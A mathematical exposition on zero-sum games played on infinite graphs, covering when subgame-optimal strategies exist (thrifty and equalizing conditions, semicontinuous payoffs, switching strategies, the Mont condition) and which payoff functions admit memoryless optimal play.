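Conversely, suppose σ is subgame-optimal and h ends at a vertex of Max. Then aVal(hσ(h)) ≥ aVal(hσ(h), σ) = aVal(h, σ) = aVal(h), and the one-step rule excludes strict inequality, which proves part 1. For part 2, a play that follows σ from h also follows σ from every later history h′ along it. Since σ is optimal at h′, the payoff is at least aVal(h′). This holds for every such h′, so the payoff is at least the limit of these values.

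For a prefix-independent payoff, the test is simpler because the value depends only on the current vertex. Part 1 then rules out a fixed, finite set of edges. Since there are finitely many values, the value along a play eventually stops changing, and part 2 requires that any play that stays forever among vertices of value c has payoff at least c. Bordais and colleagues prove a counterpart for win/lose games with simultaneous moves.

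Part 1 allows no losses, however small. In an example from Flesch and colleagues, Max can stop or continue at every step. Stopping after t continuations pays 1/(t + 1), and never stopping pays 0. The value starts at 1, and continuing lowers it by 1/2, then by 1/6, then by 1/12. The losses shrink, but a player who always continues loses the entire value. Part 2 holds here for every strategy, because the values tend to 0 and no payoff is negative. A player who tolerates small losses must therefore bound their sum, not just the size of each one.

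If the tolerance shrinks fast enough, however, a nearly optimal strategy must be exactly optimal. Flesch and colleagues give each history h a positive tolerance φ(h) that is smaller than the smallest loss Max could incur with one move there, and that tends to 0 along every play. Suppose σ guarantees at least aVal(h) − φ(h) after every h. No move of σ can lower the value, since the loss would exceed the tolerance, so part 1 holds. A play that follows σ has payoff at least aVal(h) − φ(h) for every later h on the play, and φ tends to 0, so part 2 holds.

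A fixed tolerance ε would not be enough. In the bounded version of 𝒜 from the previous section, the strategy of leaving once the payoff for doing so reaches 1 − ε is within ε of the value after every history, but the game has no subgame-optimal strategy.

### Gamblers and opponents

The two conditions go back to *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's study of a gambler choosing among bets. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, rebuilt their characterization on ordinary countably additive probability, which allowed a larger class of payoffs, and added conditions for ε-optimality. A strategy that meets the first condition is called "thrifty", and one that meets the second is called "equalizing". Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, report that "in great generality"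 a strategy is optimal if and only if it is both.

The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) show why, for one decision-maker who collects non-negative discounted rewards while chance moves the system. Let V\* be the best expected total reward, and let V be the expected total reward of a particular policy. After each step, add the discounted rewards collected so far to the best expected discounted reward still available from the current state. The expectation of this sum starts at V\* and never rises, because a good action only turns expected reward into collected reward and a poor one loses some. Let Λ be the limit of this expectation. The best reward still available is at least the expected reward the policy will go on to collect, so V\* ≥ Λ ≥ V.

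The policy is optimal exactly when both inequalities are equalities. It is thrifty if V\* = Λ, meaning that with probability 1 it makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes". It is equalizing if Λ = V, meaning that the expected reward still available tends to zero, so the policy does not put off collecting it forever.

For the gambler, these conditions characterize optimality from the start, but in a game they do not. In the first section's small example, picking 2 is optimal from the start but fails part 1, because it lowers the value from 5 to 2. A gambler who fails to take advantage of a lucky outcome lowers the average over all outcomes. Max, however, can fail to take advantage of Min's mistake without lowering the guarantee at the start, because the worst case is an opponent who makes no mistakes. In a game, the conditions therefore characterize subgame-optimality. The same proof shows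 that they characterize consistent-optimality if we apply them only to histories compatible with σ.

### Why keeping the value is not enough

In one reachability game, Max owns a vertex v with two edges, a loop back to v and an exit to the target. Max can always win by leaving, so the value is 1 after every history. Looping keeps the value at 1, so a strategy that loops forever satisfies part 1 at every move. But it fails part 2, because the token never reaches the target and the payoff is 0, even though the value stays at 1 throughout the play.

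No single move causes this, since a strategy that loops ten times and then leaves is subgame-optimal, and so is one that loops a million times first. The same problem arises with the mean payoff. If the loop at v has weight 0 and the exit leads to a loop of weight 1, the value is again 1 after every history, but a player who stays at v forever gets 0.

In the self-loop game, Max can satisfy both parts by leaving at some point. In the bounded version of 𝒜, the two parts conflict because part 1 forbids leaving and part 2 requires it.

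The conflict disappears if never leaving has payoff 1 instead of 0. Then returning to a forever keeps the value at 1 and has payoff 1, so it passes both parts. Flesch and colleagues make the same kind of change in a two-player game where the players take turns to continue or quit. Max's payoff from quitting is higher the later it happens, and the payoff for continuing forever is 0. No strategy without randomization passes both parts, but if the payoff for continuing forever is 2, then always continuing is subgame-optimal. In both games, the play with the changed payoff is the limit of plays that end later and later, and the conflict arose because the payoff dropped suddenly at that limit.

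### When keeping the value suffices

A sequence of plays converges to a play ρ if, for every n, all but finitely many of them have the same first n moves as ρ. A payoff function is upper semicontinuous if, whenever a sequence of plays converges to a play ρ, the limit superior of their payoffs is at most the payoff of ρ, so the payoff may jump up at the limit but not drop. The function is lower semicontinuous if the payoff may drop but not jump up, and continuous if it can do neither.

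In a finite graph with a bounded, upper semicontinuous payoff, a strategy of Max is subgame-optimal if and only if it never lowers the value. Such a strategy always exists.

To prove this, we show that part 2 holds for every play. Let ρ be a play and let hₙ be its first n moves. Max cannot guarantee more than the supremum of the payoffs of plays that begin with hₙ, so for each n some play ρₙ begins with hₙ and has payoff at least aVal(hₙ) − 1/n. The plays ρₙ converge to ρ. By upper semicontinuity, the payoff of ρ is at least the limit superior of the payoffs of the ρₙ, and hence at least the limit superior of the values aVal(hₙ), as part 2 requires.

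Only part 1 remains. By the one-step rule, each of Max's vertices has a move that keeps the value. If Max chooses such a move after every history, the resulting strategy is subgame-optimal. Max never has to plan ahead or coordinate the choices made after different histories.

Laraki, Maitra and Sudderth (2013), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Semicontinuous Payoff*, prove a much more general result for games with random and simultaneous moves. If the payoff is bounded and lower semicontinuous, the game has a value and the minimizing player has a strategy that is optimal in every subgame. Multiplying the payoff by −1 exchanges the players and turns a lower semicontinuous payoff into an upper semicontinuous one, so Max has such a strategy when the payoff is bounded and upper semicontinuous.

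The proof above treats each play separately, so part 2 can fail only on a play where the payoff is not upper semicontinuous. In the self-loop game, the only such play is the one that loops forever, so a strategy that keeps the value and avoids that play is subgame-optimal.

### Which payoffs qualify

The discounted sum is continuous. If all weights lie between w and W and two plays share their first n moves, their payoffs differ by at most λⁿ(W − w)/(1 − λ), which tends to 0 as n grows. Multi-discounted payoffs, where each label has its own discount factor, are also continuous. Kozachinskiy (2020) proves this in *Continuous Positional Payoffs*, which studies the continuous payoffs that both players can play optimally without memory.

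Inf is upper semicontinuous. The smallest weight on a play ρ occurs after finitely many moves, and every play that shares those moves also contains this weight, so its payoff is at most that of ρ. The payoff can still jump up at the limit. For example, the plays with n weights of 4 followed by a 1 all have payoff 1, but as n grows they converge to a play with only 4s, which has payoff 4. Safety is also upper semicontinuous, since a play that enters a forbidden vertex does so after finitely many moves. Sup and reachability are lower semicontinuous, so the payoff can drop at the limit. For reachability, the plays that loop n times and then reach the target all have payoff 1, but they converge to a play that loops forever and has payoff 0.

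| Payoff | At the limit of converging plays | Who only needs to keep the value |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | continuous | both players |
| Inf, safety | may jump up but not drop | Max |
| Sup, reachability | may drop but not jump up | Min |
| LimInf, LimSup, mean payoff, parity | may do either | neither player in general |

In a safety game, then, Max plays subgame-optimally by never leaving the positions from which Max can still avoid the forbidden vertices. Once the token has entered a forbidden vertex, the value is 0 and every move is optimal. The same holds for Min in a reachability game, which is why Gale and Stewart's argument in the previous section works. The argument fails in the parity example after it because the parity payoff can jump up at the limit.

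The last row of the table has a general explanation. Kozachinskiy notes that a prefix-independent payoff is continuous only if it takes a single value. Upper semicontinuity is enough to force this when the token can travel between any two vertices. Given two plays ρ and ρ′, let ρₙ be the play that follows ρ for n moves, then travels to the start of ρ′ and follows ρ′. By prefix-independence, each ρₙ has the same payoff as ρ′. Since the plays ρₙ converge to ρ, upper semicontinuity gives payoff(ρ) ≥ payoff(ρ′). Exchanging the two plays gives the reverse inequality, so all plays have the same payoff.

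If a drop is possible, keeping the value is not enough for Max, who must also eventually collect it. Max can still have a subgame-optimal strategy, as the self-loop game shows.

### A discounted game

Let the payoff be the discounted sum with factor λ = 1/2. The graph has two vertices, a and b. Max owns a, which has a loop of weight 1 and an edge of weight 3 to b. Min owns b, which has a loop of weight 2 and an edge of weight 0 to a.

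Let x be the value when the play starts at a, and y the value when it starts at b. After a first move of weight w, the rest of the play counts half, so the one-step rule gives two equations:

x = max(1 + x/2, 3 + y/2),

y = min(0 + x/2, 2 + y/2).

The solution is x = 4 and y = 2. At a, the loop gives 1 + 2 = 3 and the edge to b gives 3 + 1 = 4. At b, the edge to a gives 0 + 2 = 2 and the loop gives 2 + 1 = 3.

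There is no other solution. If d were the largest difference between two solutions in any coordinate, the right-hand sides would differ by at most d/2, so d must be 0. The same halving lets us compute the values by starting from (0, 0) and applying the right-hand sides repeatedly. This gives (3, 0), (3, 1.5), (3.75, 1.5), (3.75, 1.875) and so on, and the larger of the two errors halves at each step. Kozachinskiy extends this method, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley, to all continuous payoffs that both players can play optimally without memory.

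After a history of n moves whose discounted sum is D, the value is D + x/2ⁿ if the token is at a and D + y/2ⁿ if it is at b. For the shortest histories from a this gives:

| History | Value | What the last move did |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | |
| a, a | 1 + 4/2 = 3 | Max lost 1 |
| a, b | 3 + 2/2 = 4 | Max kept the value |
| a, b, a | 3 + 0 + 4/4 = 4 | Min kept the value |
| a, b, b | 3 + 1 + 2/4 = 4.5 | Min lost 0.5 |

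If Min goes on looping at b after this mistake, the value rises to 4.75, then to 4.875, and tends to 5, which is also the payoff of the play: 3 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 5. If the payoff function is upper semicontinuous, the payoff of every play is at least the limit superior of the values along it. If the function is lower semicontinuous, the payoff is at most their limit inferior. When the function is continuous, both bounds hold, so the values along every play converge to its payoff.

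So the payoff of any play equals the value at the start, plus everything Min has lost through mistakes, minus everything Max has lost. In this game, a player who loops on the nth move loses 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, whichever player it is. For example, if Max loops at a forever, Max loses 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the payoff is 4 − 2 = 2, which matches the sum of the weights along the play. Because every loop loses something, each player has exactly one subgame-optimal strategy. Max always moves from a to b, and Min always moves back.

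## Can one strategy be optimal after every history at once?

A single strategy can be optimal after every history, or subgame-optimal, if an optimal strategy exists after each history and the value cannot rise infinitely often along a play. If the value can rise infinitely often, Max may have an optimal strategy after each history but no subgame-optimal strategy, even on a graph with four vertices.

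Suppose that for every history h, Max has a strategy σₕ that is optimal at h. We want to combine these strategies into one that is optimal after every history.

### Why Max should not change strategies at every move

Even if each σₕ is optimal after history h, the strategy that makes the move σₕ prescribes after each h may not be optimal. Le Roux (2013) gives an example in *Infinite sequential Nash equilibrium*. A single player writes an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and wins unless every digit is 0. After any number of zeros, the plan "write one more 0 and then only ones" wins, so it is optimal. But a player who adopts this plan anew before every move writes only zeros and loses.

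Each of these plans works if the player carries it out, but the player loses by repeatedly switching to a new plan that postpones the 1. Le Roux therefore lets a player change strategy only when the current one is no longer optimal.

### The switching construction

Let c(h) be the strategy that Max is following after the history h. At the start, c(v₀) is any strategy that is optimal there. When the token moves from the end of h to a vertex u, Max proceeds as follows:

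- If c(h) is optimal at hu, Max keeps it, so c(hu) = c(h).
- If c(h) is not optimal at hu, Max switches to a strategy that is, so c(hu) = σₕᵤ.

The switching strategy σ makes the move that c(h) prescribes after h. By construction, c(h) is optimal at h for every history h. This includes histories in which Max made moves that σ would not make, because Max checks for optimality after every move by either player.

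Once Max follows σ, a switch can happen only after a mistake by Min, meaning a move that raises the value. If h ends at a vertex of Max and c(h) moves to u, the guarantee of c(h) after the move is still aVal(h). By the one-step rule, aVal(hu) is at most aVal(h), so c(h) is still optimal at hu and the value has not changed. If h ends at a vertex of Min, the guarantee of c(h) already allows for every move Min could make, so no move lowers it. If the value stays the same, c(h) remains optimal and Max has no reason to switch.

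Max does not always need to switch strategies when the value rises. In the small example of the first section, the strategies "pick 5" and "pick 2" are both optimal at the start, where the value is 1. If Max begins with "pick 2" and Min mistakenly moves to m, the value rises to 5 and Max switches to "pick 5". If Max begins with "pick 5", Max can keep it, because it already exploits the mistake.

**Theorem.** Suppose Max has an optimal strategy after every history, and the value rises only finitely often along every play in which Max follows σ from some history onwards. Then σ is subgame-optimal.

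To prove this, take any history h and any play that follows σ from h onwards. The value never falls after h, because σ's moves preserve it and Min's moves cannot lower it. Max switches strategies after h only when the value rises, so there are finitely many switches. Let h′ be the history at which the last switch happens, or h if there is none. From h′ onwards Max follows the single strategy c(h′), which is optimal at h′. The payoff is therefore at least aVal(h′), which is at least aVal(h). Min's moves were arbitrary, so σ guarantees aVal(h) after h.

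The strategy σ always passes part 1 of the previous section's test, since it never lowers the value. It also passes part 2 on every play where the value rises finitely many times, so it can fail only on plays where the value rises infinitely often. Le Roux and Pauly address these plays in their 2014 paper. They show that if every such play has a payoff at least as high as each value along it, then having an optimal strategy for each history implies that a single strategy is subgame-optimal. They call this step a "quantifier inversion" because it exchanges "for every history" and "some strategy". The lemma does not require a finite number of moves at each turn. Upper semicontinuous payoff functions meet its condition because the payoff of a play is never below the limit of the values along it.

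Proofs often replace a strategy at a single history. Brenguier and colleagues write σ[h ← τ] for the strategy that follows σ and switches to τ at h, and use it to improve a strategy that does badly at h. Such a proof needs only one replacement, but subgame-optimality may require infinitely many, and the limit of infinitely many improvements need not be an improvement.

### Payoffs for which switching works

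If the payoff takes only finitely many values, say m, we already know that Max has an optimal strategy after each history. The value is always one of these m payoffs, so it can rise at most m − 1 times while Max follows σ. Max therefore has a subgame-optimal strategy in every such game, and the proof uses neither determinacy nor Borel sets.

In a win/lose game, Max therefore switches at most once after starting to follow σ. As long as Max cannot force a win, every strategy is optimal, so Max keeps the current one. If Min makes a mistake that lets Max force a win, and the current strategy does not force one, Max switches to a winning strategy and never changes again. This works even in the undetermined game built with the axiom of choice.

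Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan derive the theorem for both players at once from Martin's theorem. In every zero-sum game with a Borel payoff whose values are "bounded and discrete", both players have subgame-optimal strategies. Here "discrete" has to mean that there are finitely many payoffs. The bounded version of 𝒜 has payoffs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, which are bounded and each isolated from the others, but Max does not have an optimal strategy even from the start. Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan reduce to payoffs with a finite range before stating the theorem.

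Finiteness can be relaxed to the condition that the set of payoffs contains no infinite strictly increasing sequence. We saw in the section on determinacy that Max then has an optimal strategy from the start, and the same argument applies to every residual game. The value also cannot rise infinitely often while Max follows σ. If it did, then for each rise there would be a play, compatible with an optimal strategy from before the rise, whose payoff is at least the old value but less than the new one. These payoffs would form an infinite strictly increasing sequence. Le Roux uses the same condition for games with many players, where it ensures that no player revises a strategy infinitely often.

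Prefix-independent payoffs can take infinitely many values, but on a graph with n vertices aVal takes at most n values, one for each vertex. If Max has an optimal strategy from every vertex, Max also has one after every history, and the value can rise at most n − 1 times while Max follows σ, so σ is subgame-optimal. Vertices with equal values form groups, and Max needs to switch strategies only when Min moves the token into a group with a higher value. Bordais and colleagues use the same groups when moves are simultaneous, combining one strategy for each group.

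Together with the previous section's result for continuous payoffs, this implies that Max has a subgame-optimal strategy for every payoff in the first section's table. The discounted sum is continuous, both versions of the mean payoff are prefix-independent and Max can attain their values, and all the other payoffs take finitely many values.

### The gift game

In the next game, Max has an optimal strategy after each history but no subgame-optimal strategy. In each round, Min gives Max a gift or withholds it, and then Max writes the letter a or b. The graph has four vertices. Max owns "gift" and "no gift", each with edges to a and b. Min owns a and b, each with edges to "gift" and "no gift". The token starts at b.

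The payoff depends on how many gifts Min gives in the whole play.

- If Min gives k gifts in all, the payoff is 1 − 1/(k + 1), whatever Max writes.
- If Min gives infinitely many gifts, the payoff is the run-length payoff of Max's letters from the section on determinacy: 1 − 1/(L + 1) if the runs of a's are bounded and L is the greatest length that keeps recurring, and 0 otherwise.

After a history in which Min has given k gifts, the value is 1 − 1/(k + 1). It is at most this because Min can stop giving gifts, which makes the payoff exactly 1 − 1/(k + 1). Max can guarantee this value by repeatedly writing k a's followed by one b. If Min gives only finitely many more gifts, the total is at least k, so the payoff is at least 1 − 1/(k + 1). If Min gives infinitely many, the recurring run has length k and the payoff is exactly 1 − 1/(k + 1). The letters Max wrote earlier do not matter, because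 the run-length payoff is prefix-independent.

| Gifts so far | Value | What Max can repeat to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | b |
| 1 | 1/2 | ab |
| 2 | 2/3 | aab |
| 3 | 3/4 | aaab |
| 9 | 9/10 | nine a's, then b |

Suppose that one strategy σ were optimal after every history, and let Min give a gift in every round. After k rounds the value is 1 − 1/(k + 1), so σ must guarantee at least that much. Since this holds for every k, the resulting play must have a payoff of at least 1. But no play in this game has a payoff of 1, so Max has no subgame-optimal strategy. Max has no consistent-optimal strategy either, because the argument uses only histories compatible with σ.

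Determinacy cannot be the obstacle, because after every history both players have optimal strategies and these guarantee the same value. Min's memoryless strategy of withholding every gift is subgame-optimal. The game also differs from 𝒜, where no strategy attains the value at the start.

The switching strategy does especially badly here. Suppose that after k gifts Max aims for runs of k a's, writing another a whenever the current run is shorter than k. If Min gives a gift in every round, the target length grows before Max can reach it, so Max writes a forever and gets 0, although the value along the play tends to 1. If Min instead gives one gift after each completed run, Max writes runs of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and again gets 0.

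No single letter Max plays lowers the value, because only gifts change it. Every strategy therefore passes part 1 of the test but fails part 2 when the gifts never stop.

For any ε > 0, Max can still get within ε of the value after every history by fixing a number N with 1/(N + 1) ≤ ε and always writing N a's followed by one b. After k gifts, this strategy guarantees the smaller of 1 − 1/(k + 1) and 1 − 1/(N + 1), which is less than ε below the value. For ε = 0.1, N = 9 is enough.

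The rounding argument from the section on determinacy extends this to every bounded payoff, because the rounded game has a subgame-optimal strategy. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) also shows that in games with chance and simultaneous moves, for every ε > 0, each player has one strategy that is ε-optimal in every subgame. It credits the proof to Ayala Mashiah-Yaakovi.

### The Mont condition

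In their 2016 paper, Le Roux and Pauly give a condition on the payoff that makes endless switching harmless. They call a play regular if it eventually repeats one cycle forever. Let h₀ρ be a regular play, where ρ is the part after the history h₀, and let h₁, h₂, h₃, … be detours, meaning paths that leave the last vertex of h₀ and return to it. The payoff is Mont if the following holds for all such plays and detours:

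if payoff(h₀ρ) < payoff(h₀h₁ρ) < payoff(h₀h₁h₂ρ) < …, then payoff(h₀ρ) < payoff(h₀h₁h₂h₃…).

In words, if every further detour before settling into ρ improves the payoff, then taking detours forever must be better than taking none. It must also be better than stopping after any finite number, since we can apply the condition with h₀h₁…hₙ in place of h₀.

Many payoff functions satisfy the condition. It holds trivially if the payoff takes only finitely many values, since these cannot keep increasing, or if the payoff is prefix-independent, since a detour before ρ never changes it. It also holds if the payoff is upper semicontinuous, because the plays with more and more detours converge to the play with endless detours, whose payoff is therefore at least the limit of theirs.

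The gift game violates the condition. Let ρ be the continuation in which Min never gives a gift and Max always writes b, and let each detour be one round in which Min gives a gift and Max writes b. With n detours the payoff is 1 − 1/(n + 1), so every detour improves it. But endless detours produce infinitely many gifts and only b's, so the payoff is 0, the same as with no detours.

### How the condition tames endless switching

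Le Roux and Pauly apply the condition to a switching strategy. They assume that Max has finitely many finite-memory strategies t₁, …, tₖ such that, after every history, at least one of them is optimal. Max follows one of the tᵢ until it is no longer optimal and then switches to one that is. A similar assumption about Min implies that Min has a finite list of finite-memory replies. Whichever tᵢ Max is following after a history, one reply on this list is a best response, so it holds Max to exactly the guarantee of tᵢ.

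If a play contains only finitely many switches, the proof of the theorem above applies. Suppose instead that Max switches infinitely often after some history h, at the histories g₁, g₂, g₃, … along the play. In this case, the proof compares the real play with hypothetical plays in which Max stops switching.

At each gₙ, if Max kept the newly chosen strategy forever and Min used a best response from the list, play would follow a continuation ρₙ. The payoff of gₙρₙ equals aVal(gₙ), because Max's strategy is optimal at gₙ and Min's response limits the payoff to what that strategy guarantees.

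There are only finitely many different continuations ρₙ, because both players use automata from finite lists, and the current vertex, the two chosen automata and their states determine everything that happens next. For the same reason, each ρₙ eventually repeats a cycle. Since there are infinitely many switches, some continuation ρ′ occurs at infinitely many of them. Let f₀, f₁, f₂, … be the histories at these switches.

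All these histories end at the vertex where ρ′ begins, so the part of the real play between one and the next is a detour. The value rises at every switch and never falls in between, so

payoff(f₀ρ′) < payoff(f₁ρ′) < payoff(f₂ρ′) < ….

The Mont condition applies here, and the actual play is the one with endless detours. Its payoff is therefore greater than the payoff of f₀ρ′, which equals aVal(f₀), and aVal(f₀) is at least aVal(h). So Max gets more than aVal(h) on every play with endless switching, and the switching strategy is subgame-optimal.

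The proof does not assume that the game is determined. Le Roux and Pauly assume that a finite automaton can decide whether each tᵢ is optimal after a given history, but they need this only to bound the memory of the switching strategy.

### Can the Mont condition be dropped?

The gift game does not show that the Mont condition is needed in this proof, because Max has no suitable finite list there. Against endless gifts, a finite-memory strategy produces runs of bounded length or stops writing b, so every finite list fails once Min has given enough gifts. Another game in Le Roux and Pauly's 2016 paper does show that the condition is needed. They credit the idea to Axel Haddad and Thomas Brihaye. They use the game to show that two players with different payoffs may have no equilibrium, but it also works here if Min opposes Max.

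The token travels around the cycle x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and back to x₁. Max owns x₁ and x₂, and Min owns y₁ and y₂. At each vertex, the owner can instead send the token to an exit, where it stays forever. If the token reaches the exit, Max's payoff is the number of visits to Min's vertices. If it never does, the payoff is −1.

Suppose the token is at x₁ after n visits to Min's vertices. If Max leaves at once, the payoff is n. If Max moves on to y₁, the count becomes n + 1. The payoff is then n + 1 if Min leaves there, and also if Min moves on and Max leaves at x₂. Max can therefore guarantee n + 1, but no more, because Min can leave at y₁. So the positional strategy "move on at x₁, leave at x₂" is optimal at x₁, and "move on at x₂, leave at x₁" is optimal at x₂. Both are optimal at Min's vertices, so these two positional strategies cover every history.

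To play subgame-optimally, however, Max would have to move on at both x₁ and x₂ every time, because leaving always gives up 1. If Min also always moves on, the token never reaches the exit and the payoff is −1. So Max has no subgame-optimal strategy, although two positional strategies suffice if Max may choose between them after each history. The payoff violates the Mont condition, since each lap before leaving adds 2 to the payoff but endless laps give −1.

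The Mont condition becomes unnecessary if bounded memory suffices in every graph. Le Roux and Pauly assume that, in every graph where one player makes all the moves, some amount of memory is enough to reach every threshold the player can reach. The condition then holds automatically when all the detours are the same. Suppose it failed for a repeated detour, so that more laps were always better but endless laps were no better than none. On a graph with just this loop and an exit, the player would need more and more laps to reach higher thresholds. But a player with M memory states leaves within M laps or never leaves, so no fixed M would be enough.

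In this case, the proof only needs to cover identical detours. A finite automaton can carry out the switching strategy, and Min has a finite-memory best response to it, so it is enough to consider plays in which both players use automata. Such a play eventually repeats a cycle, and the proof can treat the detours between switches as copies of one path.

For a single game, the Mont condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if we add an edge from s₁ to a loop with payoff 1 in the bounded version of 𝒜, the payoff still violates the condition because all the old plays remain. But Max has a subgame-optimal strategy that takes the new edge whenever the token is at s₁.

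In a 2014 paper, Le Roux and Pauly give a condition on plays that branch off from a limit play at later and later moves of the same player. If that player's payoffs on these plays keep increasing, the limit play must give that player a higher payoff than any of them. They prove that, for Borel payoffs, this condition holds exactly when every game obtained by deleting moves, with finitely many choices left at each turn, has a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are optimal from the start. Deleting the new edge from the extended version of 𝒜 restores the original game, which has no optimal strategy. In the gift game, deleting Min's option to withhold gifts also leaves a game without an optimal strategy, because Max then has only the run-length payoff.

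## Which payoff functions allow optimal play without memory?

Both players have optimal memoryless strategies on every finite graph exactly when the payoff is monotone and selective, two properties that Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka identified in 2005. Mean payoff, parity and the discounted sum have both properties. One-player graphs are enough to test a payoff for them. When a payoff has both, the players can choose memoryless strategies that are optimal from every vertex and after every history.

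The payoff depends only on the labels of the edges that the token crosses. These labels come from a fixed finite set, so the same payoff function applies to every graph labelled from that set. We write φ(α) for the payoff of a play whose labels form the infinite word α. Kozachinskiy calls a payoff positionally determined if, in every finite graph, each player has a single positional strategy that is optimal from every vertex, and the lower bound that one player's strategy guarantees on the payoff equals the upper bound that the other's guarantees.

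### Mean payoff and the first cycle

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski introduced mean-payoff games and proved them positionally determined, as Ohlmann (2026) recounts in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*. Their 1979 paper compares the infinite game with a finite one that stops when the token first revisits a vertex. The finite game's payoff is the average weight of the cycle this closes. On a graph with n vertices, the finite game ends within n moves, so we can find its value ν and optimal strategies by working backwards from the final positions, as Zermelo did.

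Max can use the finite strategy in the infinite game by remembering a path without repeated vertices. Whenever the token closes a cycle, Max deletes the cycle from memory and continues as if it had not happened. Every deleted cycle has an average of at least ν. At any time, the moves so far consist of deleted cycles and at most n − 1 moves still in memory, which hardly affect the average of a long play. The long-run average is therefore at least ν in both versions of the mean payoff. Min can do the same, so the value is ν and both players attain it. This is the separate proof that the mean payoff needed in the first section.

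Max's strategy here has finite memory but is not positional. We can remove the memory by induction on the number of edges, and the same argument works for many payoffs besides the mean payoff.

### Fairly mixing payoffs

In 2004 Gimbert and Zielonka proved that every payoff they called fairly mixing is positionally determined. A payoff is fairly mixing if it has the following three properties, where u and the uᵢ are non-empty finite words and α and β are infinite words.

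- Order: if φ(α) ≤ φ(β), then φ(uα) ≤ φ(uβ).
- Repetition: φ(uα) lies between φ(uuu…) and φ(α).
- Shuffling: φ(u₀u₁u₂…) lies between the infimum and the supremum of the set that contains φ(u₀u₂u₄…), φ(u₁u₃u₅…) and the numbers φ(uᵢuᵢuᵢ…) for all i.

Suppose Max owns a vertex v with at least two outgoing edges. We divide these edges into two groups and form two smaller graphs, G₁ and G₂, each keeping only one group at v. By induction, both players have positional optimal strategies in each smaller graph. Let σ₁ and τ₁ be Max's and Min's strategies in G₁, and let τ₂ be Min's strategy in G₂. Let c be the value of v in G₁, and suppose the value of v in G₂ is at most c. We claim that σ₁ is optimal in the whole graph.

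It guarantees the same payoffs as in G₁, because Min has the same moves in both graphs. To show that Max cannot do better, let Min start with τ₁, switch to τ₂ whenever Max leaves v by an edge of G₂, and switch back to τ₁ whenever Max leaves v by an edge of G₁.

We cut any play from v against this strategy wherever Max changes from one group of edges to the other. Each piece except perhaps the last starts and ends at v. Since τ₁ and τ₂ are positional, repeating one such piece forever gives a play of the smaller graph it came from, in which Min follows the optimal strategy, so its payoff is at most c. If Max changes groups infinitely often, joining all the pieces from G₁ gives a play with payoff at most c for the same reason, as does joining all the pieces from G₂. The shuffling property therefore bounds the payoff of the original play by c. If Max changes groups only finitely often, the last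 piece is infinite and has payoff at most c by itself. We then put the earlier pieces back in front of it, starting with the latest, and the repetition property keeps the payoff at or below c each time.

Suppose a play starts at another vertex s and reaches v after a word u. The rest of the play, α, has payoff at most c. Let β be the word produced from v when Max follows σ₁ and Min follows τ₁, so that φ(β) = c. Then φ(α) ≤ φ(β), so φ(uα) ≤ φ(uβ) by the order property. Since uβ is the word of a play of G₁ in which Min follows τ₁, its payoff is at most the value of s in G₁.

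Min's strategy in this proof needs one bit of memory to record which group Max used last. But Min also has a positional optimal strategy, because we can repeat the argument with the roles exchanged, at a vertex where Min has a choice.

**Mean payoff.** Mean payoff is prefix-independent, meaning that φ(uα) = φ(α), and every such payoff satisfies order and repetition. For shuffling, first consider the limit superior version. After any number of moves, the average over the whole play is a weighted average of the averages over the even-numbered and odd-numbered pieces, so its limit superior is at most the larger of theirs. It can be smaller than both of theirs because the two averages may peak at different times, so the lower bound uses the single pieces instead. At the end of each piece, the average so far is a weighted average of the pieces' own averages, so it is at least their infimum. The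 same two arguments prove the opposite bounds for the limit inferior.

**Parity.** The greatest colour that occurs infinitely often in u₀u₁u₂… is the larger of the greatest colours that occur infinitely often in u₀u₂u₄… and in u₁u₃u₅…. The combined play therefore has the same winner as at least one of those two sequences.

**Discounted sum.** Let u have n letters and discounted sum D. As in the first section, φ(uα) = D + λⁿφ(α), so order holds. Since φ(uuu…) = D/(1 − λⁿ), we have φ(uα) = (1 − λⁿ)φ(uuu…) + λⁿφ(α). This is a weighted average, so repetition holds. Applying this identity repeatedly shows that φ(u₀u₁u₂…) is a weighted average of the numbers φ(uᵢuᵢuᵢ…), which proves shuffling.

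A payoff can be positionally determined without being fairly mixing. Take λ = 1/2, and let Max win if the discounted sum is at least 5/4. Each player's positional optimal strategies for the discounted sum are also optimal here because, as Kozachinskiy observes, applying a non-decreasing function to a positionally determined payoff leaves it positionally determined. But the order property fails. The sequences 0, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 0, … have sums 0 and 1/2, so both lose. Putting a 1 in front of each makes the sums 1 and 5/4, so only the first still loses.

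### Monotony, selectivity and one-player graphs

Gimbert and Zielonka's exact condition avoids this problem with ties by comparing sets of plays rather than single plays. For a set M of finite words that some finite automaton recognises, let [M] be the set of infinite words whose every prefix is also a prefix of some word in M. We can think of M as the paths through one part of a graph and of [M] as the plays that stay there. After a finite word x, such a set N is a better option than M if some word in [xN] has a higher payoff than every word in [xM].

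- Monotony: if N is better than M after some word x, then M is not better than N after any word y.
- Selectivity: no word in [x(M ∪ N)\*K] pays more than every word in [xM\*], [xN\*] and [xK].

Selectivity concerns a vertex from which Max can make two kinds of round trip, M and N, and can eventually leave by K. It means that mixing the two kinds is never better for Max than the best of making only M-trips, making only N-trips and leaving at once. A payoff φ is positionally determined if and only if φ and −φ each have both properties, where −φ accounts for Min.

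Monotony holds for parity and the mean payoff because the past does not affect them, and for the discounted sum because φ(xα) − φ(xβ) equals φ(α) − φ(β) times a positive number. Selectivity holds for the mean payoff because a mixture of trips cannot have a better average than the best available from trips of one kind. For parity, suppose a mixture of infinitely many trips wins. Then the greatest colour c that occurs infinitely often is even, and from some point on no greater colour appears. Max can therefore win by repeating any later trip that contains c. For the discounted sum, the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs from repeating each trip, so it cannot exceed the best of them.

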